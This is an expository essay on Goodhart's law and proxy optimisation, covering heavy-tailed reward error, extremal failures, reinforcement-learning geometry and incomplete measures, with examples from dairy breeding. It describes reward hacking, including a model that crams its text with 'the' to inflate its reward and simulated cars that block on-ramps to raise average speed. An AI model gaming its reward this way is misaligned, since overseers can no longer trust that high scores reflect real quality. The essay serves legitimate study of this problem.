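Developers who train a language model on a reward model usually subtract a penalty for KL divergence from the original model. They hope that a model that stays close to its starting point can't exploit the reward's errors much. Kwa and colleagues proved that this can fail if the reward has a heavy tail under the original model. In that case, some way of choosing outputs achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

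The proof works by making very high rewards more likely while keeping them rare. Suppose that under the original model the reward exceeds x with probability 1/x², so that the average is 2. Suppose a new model gives a reward above 100 million for one output in 10,000 and is otherwise the same. The average reward rises to about 20,000, but the KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.003 nats, compared with 0.19 for choosing the better of two draws. The extreme outputs are far more likely under the new model, but they are still too rare to add much to the divergence.

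Such a small change can't raise the average of a light-tailed goal by much. If the goal is normal with a standard deviation of 1, a change of 0.003 nats can raise its average by no more than about 0.07. The reward can therefore increase enormously while the goal barely changes. Unlike the theorems about thresholds, this one does not assume that the error and the goal are independent.

The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, in which case the goal could still improve. They are more pessimistic about training that holds the divergence to a fixed limit. Once a model has found outputs with huge errors, making those errors more severe adds little divergence, and the model can offset the increase by giving up improvements in quality.

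When the error and the goal are independent and both have light tails, as with two normal variables, loosening the penalty lets the goal rise without limit.

The same team tested the heavy-tailed failure in a small experiment. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, by reinforcement learning with a target for the KL divergence. They used a reward model's score as the goal and created the proxy by adding a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" somewhat too often. Later it produced text crammed with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The experiment shows that ordinary training can find such an exploit, although the team had added this one deliberately. They note that capping the reward, as developers often do, would have prevented the result.

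Capping the reward causes its own problem when the goal itself is heavy-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, for example, and a capped reward would penalise a trading system no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

### When the error depends on the goal

These results depend on the error being independent of the goal. Without independence, even light-tailed error can easily be unsafe, as an example from Kwa and colleagues shows. Let the goal be normal with a standard deviation of 1. Options worth between −1 and 1 have normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. The proxy is right on average at every level of the goal. Yet under strong selection the goal levels off at 1, because the best options have no error to raise their scores and mediocre options with large positive errors displace them. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should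 be 1, since options worth nearly 1 need the smallest error to be selected.) If every option had this normal error, the goal would rise without limit, so measuring the best options more accurately makes the final choice worse in this example.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the goal falls without limit as the proxy rises. The goal is never above 0 and averages −1. At every level of the goal, the error averages zero and has the same variance, so the usual accuracy checks would not reveal the problem. But the error's tail gets heavier as options get worse. Its density falls as x^−5 for options worth 0, as x^−4.5 for options worth −1, and almost as slowly as x^−4 for terrible ones. Higher proxy values therefore come increasingly from bad options with large errors, and the search selects worse and worse options.

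However, the fall is very slow. By a rough calculation, the threshold has to reach around 10^43 times the scale of the error before the selected options average −10. No real search could apply that much pressure. The example proves that unbiased error with a fixed variance gives no guarantee in the limit, but it is poor evidence that such a collapse is likely in practice.

Majka and El-Mhamdi studied dependence between the goal and the error more systematically. In their first case the two are jointly normal, and the goal has the larger variance. The goal then keeps rising under selection whatever their correlation, and it rises faster for each unit of proxy when the correlation is negative. If the goal has a variance of 1 and the error a variance of 0.5, the expected goal rises by 0.67 for each unit of proxy when the two are independent. With a covariance of −0.5 it rises by 1, and with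 a covariance of +0.5 by only 0.6, because the error then accounts for more of any high score.

Their second case is much more damaging. The goal has an exponential distribution with an average of 1 and a minimum of 0. The error follows a power law, but the largest errors belong to the options with the lowest goal values. Given a goal value of V, the error exceeds x with probability

exp(−V · ((x/η)^(b−1) − 1)) for x ≥ η,

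where η is the smallest possible error and b sets how fast the tail falls. As the threshold t rises, the expected goal shrinks towards zero like (η/t)^(b−1). The search therefore ends up with the worst options available.

This collapse does not require extreme selection pressure. With η = 0.1 and b = 3, only 1% of options have an error above 1. The expected goal first rises from 1 to about 6.6, when the chooser keeps one option in 1,000. It falls back to 1 at about one in 14,000 and is practically zero at one in 100,000.

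Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, which would reverse the main lesson of the earlier work. This is true for a given threshold, but fewer options pass that threshold when the tail is lighter. The fraction that passes is about (η/t)^(b−1), the same as the expected goal. So for a given fraction kept, the weight of the tail makes no difference in their example. The goal falls because the bad options have the big errors.

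The papers' labels conflict even for the power-law column in the table. That outcome counts as "strong" for El-Mhamdi and Hoang because the correlation among the selected options turns negative. It is "catastrophic" for Kwa and colleagues, but only "weak" by Majka and El-Mhamdi's definitions. Maier and colleagues describe optimisation in the strong regime as "actively harmful", but with independent error it is harmful only compared with stopping sooner.

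### Do real errors have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one, Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They also used Starling to score 16,000 pieces of text written by the chatbot Llama 7B-chat. The distribution of Pythia's scores looked roughly normal, as did that of Starling's scores for the chatbot's text. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

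Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also ran an automated search for strings that Starling would score highly. The best string scored only about 2 points above the chatbot's average, and the chatbot had almost no chance of writing it. Producing it 1% of the time would take more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by about 0.02. Ordinary selection would raise the average reward far more for the same divergence.

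This is reasonable evidence that these two models had no enormous errors that were easy to reach. It is weaker evidence about reward models in general, because both models are small by current standards and 16,000 samples are too few to reveal much about outputs that appear once in a million. The team acknowledges that its search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible strings. They also measured the reward rather than the error, since measuring the error would require knowing the goal. A light-tailed reward usually means a light-tailed error, but the error could still be heavy-tailed if large errors happened to cancel large goal values.

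If the finding is right, heavy tails may not explain why the gold reward fell in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments with reward models. Light-tailed error that is independent of the goal should never cause such a fall. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the error probably depends on the goal, perhaps because outputs with large errors have features that people actively dislike. They also say that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones. Heavy tails have not been shown to cause the best-known declines in AI experiments.

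In a review of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, the researcher Vanessa Kosoy raises a more basic objection: she finds it implausible that the error and the goal are independent. A proxy usually works in the ordinary situations that led people to choose it, but fails in others. Smiles are a good sign of happiness in the world as it is, but wouldn't be if lifelike smiling dummies far outnumbered people. An expert can judge an ordinary research proposal fairly well, but superhumanly clever manipulation in a proposal would completely break the link between its rating and its quality. Kosoy does not expect such an effect to behave "like independent random noise".

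The objection limits what the theorems can predict, but it doesn't refute them. They show that independent error is enough to wipe out the gains from selection, even without manipulation or a change of circumstances, but they can't show that the error people face is usually independent. When the error depends on the goal, the outcome also depends on how good the most overrated options really are, which the tails alone don't determine.

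Thomas and Kwa had already conceded much of this. They wrote that independence fails in real life, and that training a model is not the same as keeping the outputs above a threshold. They expect complicated plans to have a wider range of true values and larger rating errors, because they can do more and are harder to judge. Dependence can also help, because some very good plans may be easier to check than mediocre ones, as with a formal proof that a computer can verify.

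Their own example was a proposal to have an untrusted AI generate AI safety research and to keep whatever human judges rate highly. They advise anyone who relies on such a scheme to have a reason to think that the judges' errors are light-tailed, that training will behave differently from selection by rating, or that error and quality depend on each other in a way that helps.

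## When extreme options differ in kind from familiar ones

Scott Garrabrant's "extremal" explanation does not need any noise. People learn that a proxy goes with the goal by looking at ordinary options. Strong selection then takes them to options that are not ordinary, where the proxy may relate to the goal quite differently. Garrabrant first described this in *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, and Manheim and Garrabrant later refined it. (Their regressional category is the noise already described, while their causal and adversarial categories concern interventions and the responses of other people.)

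For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk. His height came from a pituitary disorder, which is not what makes most tall people tall, so no amount of data on ordinary players would have revealed the problem.

### One bad option at the top

In Garrabrant's first example, the proxy U is a whole number from 0 to 1,000, with each value equally likely, and the goal V is the remainder when U is divided by 1,000. The proxy is exactly right for 1,000 of the 1,001 options, but the option with the highest score is worth 0. The correlation between proxy and goal is 0.994.

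The ten highest-scoring options are worth 895.5 on average, the top two average 499.5, and the top one is worth 0. With best-of-n, the expected goal value rises from 499 with one draw to a peak of 939 with 31 draws. It then falls back to its starting level by about 690 draws and to 7 by 5,000. The search ends at the lowest value any option has, even though the score and the goal are almost perfectly correlated.

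The rare flaws in the first worked example behaved the same way, because they had a proxy value that no ordinary option could reach.

### A boundary that forces a trade-off

Garrabrant considers his second example more realistic. U and V are normal variables with a positive correlation, but only points inside a disc are possible, so U² + V² has an upper limit. Suppose both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation is 0.8 and the disc has a radius of 5. V would average 0.8 times U at every value of U without the disc, but the disc prevents V from exceeding √(25 − U²), which shrinks to 0 as U approaches 5.

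| Proxy (U) | Options scoring at least this | Most likely goal (V) | Average goal (V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 800 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | 1 in 78,000 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 1 in 130 million | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.9 | 1 in 40 trillion | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The most likely V rises with U to about 3.1 at U = 3.9, where the line V = 0.8U meets the edge of the disc. As U increases further, the edge forces the most likely V down towards 0. The average V peaks at about 2.7, at a slightly lower U, because the edge cuts off the options with the highest V even before the line reaches it.

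The disc rules out only about one in 5,000 of the options that the normal distribution would produce, so the overall correlation is still 0.80. A chooser could examine thousands of options and see no sign of a boundary.

The harm is milder than in the first example, because V falls only towards 0, its starting average. V also falls very slowly for anyone who draws options at random, and it still averages 2.4 at the one-in-a-million level. But a process that constructs options deliberately, or improves one step by step, can reach the most extreme options without waiting for rare draws.

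### Two ways to leave the familiar range

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes of extremal failure. One is "model insufficiency", where the same relationship holds everywhere but people have simplified it. Suppose the goal is really V = U − U²/20, and every option anyone has seen has a U between 0 and 2. In that range, a straight line fits almost perfectly, with a correlation above 0.999. But V peaks at U = 10, falls back to 0 at U = 20 and is negative beyond that.

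In a "change in regime", the relationship itself changes at extreme values. For example, the way wind speed rises with height near the ground differs from the way it rises above the atmospheric boundary layer, the part of the air that the surface directly affects. The measurement can also be wrong, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

The distinction matters for forecasting. Enough precise measurements of ordinary data would reveal that a relationship had been simplified, in this case by showing a slight curve, but they may give no sign of a change in regime.

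### Policies as points in a polytope

Garrabrant's examples assume a boundary or a bad option. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows how boundaries arise in a standard model of an agent that learns from rewards.

The agent moves between a finite number of states and chooses among a finite number of actions in each. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Every policy has an occupancy measure, η, which lists how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The total reward of a policy is then a simple sum:

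total reward = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a),

where R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s.

Each policy thus becomes a point in space, with one coordinate for each pair of state and action. Together the points fill a polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners. The corners are policies that never choose at random. On each face, the agent never takes some action in some state, and the polytope ends there because the frequency of an action cannot fall below zero.

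A reward function is a direction in this space, and the total reward rises as a policy moves in that direction. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is 0 degrees, they rank all policies identically. If the angle is below 90 degrees, a step straight towards higher proxy reward also raises the true reward.

That guarantee lasts only until the path meets a face. The agent must then turn and move along the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, and the true reward may keep rising or start to fall.

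A two-dimensional polytope can show both outcomes. Suppose the true reward points 45 degrees away from the proxy, and both have length 1. Each unit of distance in the proxy's direction adds 1 to the proxy reward and cos 45°, or 0.71, to the true reward. The path then meets a face whose perpendicular points 30 degrees away from the proxy, on the same side as the true reward. Each further unit along the face adds sin 30°, or 0.5, to the proxy reward but lowers the true reward by sin(45° − 30°), or 0.26.

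If the true reward pointed 45 degrees to the other side of the proxy, the change would be sin(30° + 45°), or +0.97. The proxy is equally accurate in both cases, and someone who sees only the proxy reward cannot tell them apart.

The true reward can fall along a face only if the angle between the true reward and the proxy is larger than the angle between the proxy and the face's perpendicular. This explains why better proxies are safer. Karwowski and colleagues also proved that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along the path. Each new face turns the path further from the proxy's direction, so the true reward becomes more likely to fall as optimisation continues.

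Optimisation starts to do harm when the agent has used up the changes that raise both the proxy reward and the true reward. After that, any change that raises one lowers the other. The proxy itself does not change at this point.

To see how often this happens, the team generated small artificial environments, including grids, grids with a cliff, trees and random networks of up to 512 states. They drew random pairs of reward functions and blended each pair to create proxies at various distances from the true reward. They increased the optimisation pressure by making the agent choose high-value actions more consistently. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases.

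Proxies further from the true reward produced larger and earlier falls. Agents that discounted future rewards more heavily had smaller falls. The number of states made no clear difference. The falls were usually small. In follow-up tests on random networks, the average fall was typically a few per cent or less of the gap between the worst and best policies.

The 19.3% figure describes these environments and this way of drawing rewards, so it is not an estimate for real systems. But it shows that optimisation can go from helping to harming even without noise or a deliberately bad proxy. A commenter on the team's blog post, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, added that training a language model is probably very unlike climbing steadily through such a polytope.

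### The price of stopping in time

The geometry leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developers know that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, but not in which direction. If the path runs at an angle α to the proxy, the least favourable true reward is at an angle of α + θ to the path. That reward starts to fall when the angle exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently, when cos α drops below sin θ. With rewards of length 1, cos α is the proxy gain per unit of distance, which the developers can measure. They should stop as soon as it drops below sin θ.

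In the flat example, θ is 45 degrees, so the threshold is 0.71. The gain along the face is only 0.5, so the agent stops when it reaches the face. Stopping avoids a loss of 0.26 per unit if the true reward lies on one side of the proxy, but gives up a gain of 0.97 per unit if it lies on the other. If the proxy were at most 20 degrees off, the threshold would be 0.34 and the agent could safely continue along the face.

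The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but on average it lost between about 10% of the true reward, in random networks, and 44%, in grids with a cliff. The losses varied widely. In random networks the median loss was only about 0.1%, and in some runs stopping early increased the true reward. Even among the cases with a fall, the team's fitted trend implies that stopping early increased the true reward on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the gap between the worst and best policies.

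Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule when it is essential to avoid a fall. They also suggest using it as a signal to collect more information about the true reward, improve the proxy and then continue.

The guarantee depends on knowing θ, and it fails if the true angle is larger than the developers believe. One commenter worried that an agent rewarded for moving right in a Mario game would have to stop before the first pit, because learning to move right at first also makes falling in more likely, and falling in might be the true goal. Another replied that a bound on the angle rules out goals so opposed to the proxy. When asked how to obtain such a bound, the second commenter knew of some ideas but did not yet think highly of any.

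### Close everywhere, or only where people have looked

The AI-safety researcher John Wentworth objected in the same discussion that the geometric account misses the central problem, which he thinks is generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within ε of the goal for every option, then optimising it is nearly harmless:

V(pick) ≥ U(pick) − ε ≥ U(best) − ε ≥ V(best) − 2ε.

If the proxy is within ε of the true value for every option, the chosen option is at most 2ε worse than the best one, however strong the search. Wentworth argued that in the cases people worry about, the proxy is not roughly right once the search leaves a certain range. A rule that relies on a known limit on the angle between the proxy and the true objective assumes that this failure does not occur.

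One of the paper's co-authors largely accepted this. The angle gives equal weight to every action in every state, including states that hardly any sensible policy would reach. Two rewards can therefore nearly agree on the behaviour people observe and still be far apart by this measure. The results are useful mainly when developers can estimate the distance during training.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behaviour observed under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving. The two rewards can differ by any amount in situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches.

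In one simulation, a few self-driving cars help to regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is to reduce total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But when researchers trained the cars on average speed alone, the cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. By the true measure, the result was about 25 times as bad as ordinary driving.

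Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp permanently, so data on ordinary driving contained almost no examples of this strategy. Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in all five environments they tested. The proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimising it left the true reward below its starting level. They picked most of these environments because earlier work had found such failures there, so the result supports the explanation but doesn't show how common the failures are.

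The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) gives a similar account of language models. Strong optimisation pushes a model towards kinds of output that were rare in the reward model's training data, and the score for these outputs depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

### Happiness and smiles

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximises smiles as a proxy for happiness. It would get the most smiles by filling the available space with microscopic smiley faces, which involve no happiness. Kosoy's objection to independent error, which used the example of smiling dummies, also relied on the fact that smiles can occur without happiness.

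An AI that made people truly happy would also produce more smiles than usual, though perhaps only one for every 10^30 possible. The best option for the goal therefore scores above average on the proxy, even though maximising the proxy is worthless for the goal.

Yudkowsky suggests that the curse may apply when extreme options differ in kind from familiar ones. He pictures the proxy as a landscape with many peaks. The goal, happiness, has a narrower peak, which coincides with one of the proxy's peaks because people chose the proxy for its link to happiness. But the proxy's highest peak is somewhere else.

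On this view, the result depends on how far the search can reach, even if the proxy stays the same. A weak optimiser that makes small changes to the present world could get more smiles by making people happier, and might never find an option that scores higher. One that could compare all possible arrangements of matter would choose the smiley faces.

People often overlook this asymmetry when they test proxies. They check that known successes score well on a measure, for example, that happy people smile a lot. This check is useful, but it provides little evidence about whether the highest scorers would be successes.

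### Can the explanation predict the turn?

The extremal explanation accounts well for results that are good for a long time and then suddenly turn bad. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare it to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Noise affects every level of selection, so a chooser can measure it early and allow for it. But an extremal failure can arrive "with little or no warning", because weak optimisation may never reach the region where the proxy fails.

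But this explanation is poor for forecasting, because leaving the familiar range shows only that the old evidence no longer applies. Suppose that in Garrabrant's first example the option with U = 1,000 were worth 2,000 instead of 0. The evidence from the other 1,000 options would be the same, but the strongest possible search would now give the best result.

To predict a fall, a chooser needs to know something about the boundary or about what lies beyond the familiar range. In the disc example, the radius r and the correlation ρ are enough. The most likely V peaks at U = r/√(1 + ρ²), which is 3.9 for a radius of 5 and a correlation of 0.8. For wind speeds, the instrument's rated limit is enough. In the polytope, the angles of the faces and the direction of the true reward would be enough, but the developers don't know that direction.

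A Bayesian could try to fill the gap with a prior about unfamiliar options, but Yudkowsky's objection about flawed priors applies here too. Demski and Garrabrant add that people would also misjudge proposals optimised to look good to them, so an AI that copied human judgement perfectly would still have the problem.

If ordinary options are already good because many things about them are right, as with a healthy body or a working road network, a large change in an arbitrary direction will probably spoil something. This reason to expect harm is much weaker where ordinary options are poor. Every successful new medicine was once unfamiliar, and a rule against unfamiliar options would have excluded it.

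People can also easily call a failure extremal after it has happened. The label explains something only if the extreme options differ from familiar ones in a way that people can identify without looking at the result, such as a pituitary disorder or a car parked on a ramp. The designers of the traffic system could have identified the parked car without any data on blocked ramps, by listing the ways a car can raise average speed.

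## When the measure leaves out something that matters

A goal usually has several parts, and a proxy often counts only some of them. If the parts compete for the same money, time or space, raising the measured ones eventually requires cutting the others. Optimisation can therefore first help the goal and then harm it, even if every measurement is exact and nobody tries to cheat.

### A budget with one part measured

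Suppose a school divides 100 hours between reading (a) and science (b). The goal is √a + √b, so each extra hour of a subject adds less than the one before. The proxy counts only a, and the school starts with 10 hours of reading.

| Hours of reading (proxy) | Hours of science | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 30 | 70 | 13.8 |
| 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 70 | 30 | 13.8 |
| 90 | 10 | 12.6 |
| 99 | 1 | 10.9 |
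| 100 | 0 | 10.0 |

The goal improves until the two subjects have equal time. It then falls, returning to its starting value by 90 hours of reading and ending about a fifth below it. Much of the decline comes at the end, when losing the last hour of science lowers the goal about as much as losing the first 33 hours after the peak.

The 100-hour limit forces a trade-off, as the edge of the disc did in Garrabrant's example. But here the school is at the limit from the start, and every option is an ordinary timetable.

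The turn also depends on diminishing returns. If an hour of reading were always worth twice as much as an hour of science, the goal would rise all the way to a = 100, and if it were always worth half as much, the goal would fall from the first hour moved to reading.

Early gains are likely when the measured part was the neglected one. At the start, reading gets so little time that one more hour adds about 0.15, while science loses only about 0.05. People often introduce a measure because they think something is getting too little attention, and if they are right, the first results will be good. A school with idle hours can also make early gains, by giving those hours to reading without taking any from science.

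But people also choose measures because they are easy to collect. If a school already spends 70 hours on reading, adding even one more hour does harm.

### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this idea into a general model. The state of the world has L attributes, and the person judging it prefers more of each. A constraint limits which states are possible, and increasing any attribute leaves less room to increase the others. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

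The person gives a robot a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The robot changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and pushes the proxy as close to its maximum as it can. The person knows nothing else about how the robot will behave.

Their example is a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The goal is to maximise the sum of these four values, but their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

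Suppose the two measured attributes, revenue and quality, start at 2 each and the two unmeasured ones start at about 6.8 each, so the goal, which is the total of all four, starts at 17.6. If the system raises the measured pair evenly and cuts the unmeasured pair evenly, the goal climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls, and is back at 17.6 when the proxy reaches 13.6. The proxy can rise by only another 0.6, to 14.1, but this last gain lowers the goal by 3.4.

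One of the model's two theorems shows that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise, the robot could lower an omitted attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise a measured one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this state is not necessarily bad.

According to the main theorem, fully optimising the proxy will take the goal below any given level, however low, if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever method the robot uses.

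This holds if, for every level of the goal, the possible states that reach it form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Loosely, a large enough change in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for this. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as the amount that a small increase adds to the goal, divided by the room it uses up under the constraint. The condition holds if each attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, as long as the goal and the constraint are both sums with one term per attribute, and no attribute ever reaches a point where increasing it uses almost no room.

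For example, suppose the goal is −2^(−a) − 2^(−b), where a + b = 10 and b can go below zero, as a bank balance can. The goal rises from −0.25 at a = 2 to −0.06 at a = 5, then falls to −1 at a = 10 and about −1,000 at a = 20.

### When the loss is limited

The theorem does not imply unlimited loss in every world with an incomplete proxy. The school's goal cannot fall below 10, because science cannot have fewer than zero hours. If the law guaranteed science 30 hours, the goal would end at 13.8, above where it started. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present their recommender as a case of the theorem, but its loss is limited too. The square of an attribute grows again below zero, so cutting diversity past that point frees no room.)

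If the compactness condition fails, at least one proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids the loss, but other proxies may still be harmful. For instance, if an hour of reading is always worth twice as much as an hour of science, a proxy that counts only reading is safe, while one that counts only science only does harm.

The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the fall begins. A robot that stops early, or can only move a little way, might never reach it.

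The most doubtful assumption is that cutting any attribute makes room for more of the others. Some attributes support each other. Cows give milk only after calving, so a breeder who cared only about milk would still want fertile cows.

### Limiting the robot's impact or changing its proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant. With a suitable proxy, any rise in the proxy is then an equal rise in the goal. But if the school has to keep science at 90 hours, it has no room for more reading, so the goal stays at 12.6 when it could have reached 14.1. The remedy allows progress only where resources are idle or where trading one measured feature for another raises the goal. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is also hard to implement, because the robot would have to protect a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

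They also consider letting the person replace the proxy, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, this guarantees nothing. Between two checks, the robot could destroy an enormous amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a measured one, so the policy with the best worst-case outcome is to switch it off at once.

They therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing and cuts omitted attributes only to make room for measured ones. If the person then builds the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the proxy will certainly raise the goal. The person has to check often enough to change the proxy before the ranking of sensitivities changes. For the school, this means measuring reading until both subjects have 50 hours, then stopping.

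Combining both remedies can reach the best possible state. At each step, the proxy covers the attributes with the highest and lowest sensitivity, and the robot holds everything else constant.

The remedy requires the person to know which attributes matter most at each moment, including those the proxy leaves out. Someone who knows this has already solved much of the original problem. The remedy is most plausible where people can recognise when an attribute is being neglected, even though they could not have listed every attribute that matters beforehand.

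### Paying for measurable work

Economists already knew of a similar problem with contracts, which cannot specify everything an employer wants. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares it to the problem AI designers face when they translate what they intend into a reward function.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) describes a builder renovating a home. The owner can measure whether the work is on time, but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worthless if the builder shows neither. The builder is happy to work up to a point, and finds an hour spent on keeping to schedule as tiring as an hour spent on courtesy and detail.

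A builder on a fixed wage is willing to divide the hours between speed and careful work as the owner asks. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder earns most by spending every hour on speed, so the careful work stops. The best contract therefore pays only a fixed wage.

This example has no early gain. The school moves its hours one at a time, while the builder moves all of them as soon as there is a bonus. Whether a gain comes before the harm therefore depends on how freely the resource can move as well as on what the measure omits.

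Holmstrom and Milgrom also allow for tasks that help each other. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, rewarding teachers for test results in basic skills becomes more worthwhile. When tasks can be separated, Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the measurable ones to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another. The tasks then no longer compete for one person's time, even though the employer measures nothing new.

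### Milk yield and fertility in Holstein cattle

US Holstein cows bred for milk yield became less fertile. Between 1964 and 2004, annual milk yield per cow rose by 79%, from 6,309 to 11,324 kg, but cows took about 30 days longer to conceive. In *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle*, Ma, Sonstegard and colleagues (2019) could separate the effect of breeding from that of changes on farms because the University of Minnesota had kept one line of Holsteins without selection since 1964 and bred another for high yield under the same management. Yield and fertility stayed flat in the unselected line, while both followed the national trend in the selected line.

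This is strong evidence that selection for milk was the main cause of the decline, but weaker evidence that milk and fertility compete for a resource inside the cow. Ma and colleagues attribute part of the decline to "hitchhiking", in which gene variants that reduce fertility spread along with variants that increase yield. Either way, the breeder faces a trade-off, because bulls excellent for both traits are rarer than bulls excellent for one. *Genomic selection and reproductive efficiency in dairy cattle* puts the genetic correlation between milk yield and the time from calving to conception at about 0.35.

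The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) ranks breeding animals by an index of several traits. *Selection on Net Merit to Improve Lifetime Profit* (VanRaden, 2004) reports that USDA indexes covered yield from 1971 and added productive life and a measure of udder health in 1994. In 2003 they added fertility, measured by the daughter pregnancy rate, which is the percentage of eligible cows that become pregnant in each 21-day period. According to *Identification of genes associated with reproductive function in dairy cattle*, one extra point in this rate corresponds to about four fewer days between calving and conception.

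The change in 2003 was small. Fertility received 7% of the total emphasis, and *Fertility and calving ease in Net Merit* (VanRaden and Seykora, 2003) reported a correlation of 0.98 between the new and old rankings of recently tested bulls.

Sources differ on when the decline in cow fertility reversed. Ag Proud's *Genetic tools have reversed cow fertility decline*, by a geneticist at the Council on Dairy Cattle Breeding (CDCB), gives 2000 as the turning point. CDCB's *Impact on U.S. Dairy* describes a decline that slowed from 1994 and began to reverse in the early 2000s. UW-Madison Extension's *Cow fertility in the post genomic era* dates the end of the decline to the mid-2000s.

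If the turn came early, the 2003 index could not have caused it. Bulls that farmers chose by the new index in August 2003 would have had their first daughters in mid-2004, and those daughters would not have produced milk until about 2006. Selection for productive life is a better candidate for the first improvement, because cows that conceive easily tend to stay in the herd longer, so selecting for long lives indirectly selects for fertility.

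A much larger change came with genomic selection, which ranks young animals by their DNA instead of waiting for their daughters' milk records. *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle* dates the first official genomic evaluations to January 2009. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that the average age at which bulls fathered the next generation of breeding bulls then fell from about 7 years to less than 2.5. Genetic trends for fertility, lifespan and udder health, which had been close to zero, became large and favourable. Yearly genetic gains rose by 50–100% for yield, and to three or four times their former rate for the other traits.

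These dates suggest that the wider index helped stop the decline, and that genomic selection then produced most of the genetic improvement. Genomic selection greatly increased the optimisation pressure, but yield and fertility both improved, presumably because the index now counted both. If the index had counted only milk, genomic selection would probably have made fertility fall faster.

Better farm management also contributed. *Factors That Optimize Reproductive Efficiency in Dairy Herds* notes that since 2000 the observed pregnancy rate has risen more than the genetic trend can explain, and partly credits programmes that schedule insemination. Genes still matter under identical management. In one comparison the review describes, first-time mothers in the top quarter for genetic fertility became pregnant 30 days sooner than those in the bottom quarter.

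### Did the breeders' goal fall?

In the Holstein data, a feature left out of the measure fell, but if the goal was profit, the goal probably rose throughout. Ag Proud puts the value of raising the pregnancy rate from 19% to 25% at $49 per cow per year. At that rate, the 30-day delay cost roughly $60 per cow per year. The extra 5,000 kg of milk would have more than covered this even at a profit of three cents per kilogram.

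That estimate leaves out the cows' welfare and the higher veterinary costs that Ma and colleagues mention. Someone who cares a great deal about welfare could reasonably conclude that the breeding did more harm than good. For a farmer who cared only about money, the breeding was probably still increasing profit, and adding fertility to the index would have been an easy way to increase it further.

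### Selecting hens by the group

When breeders select hens by how many eggs each one lays, the measure can leave out a hen's effect on other birds. Suppose a hen in a cage of nine lays ten more eggs than average by pushing the other eight away from the feed, and each of them lays two fewer. Her egg count makes her look like the best bird to breed from, but the cage produces six fewer eggs in total. Breeders call this influence on others an associative effect, according to *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding*.

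*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding experiment with White Leghorns that began in 1982. Muir housed each father's offspring together and kept or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that mortality was by then similar to that of unselected hens kept one to a cage.

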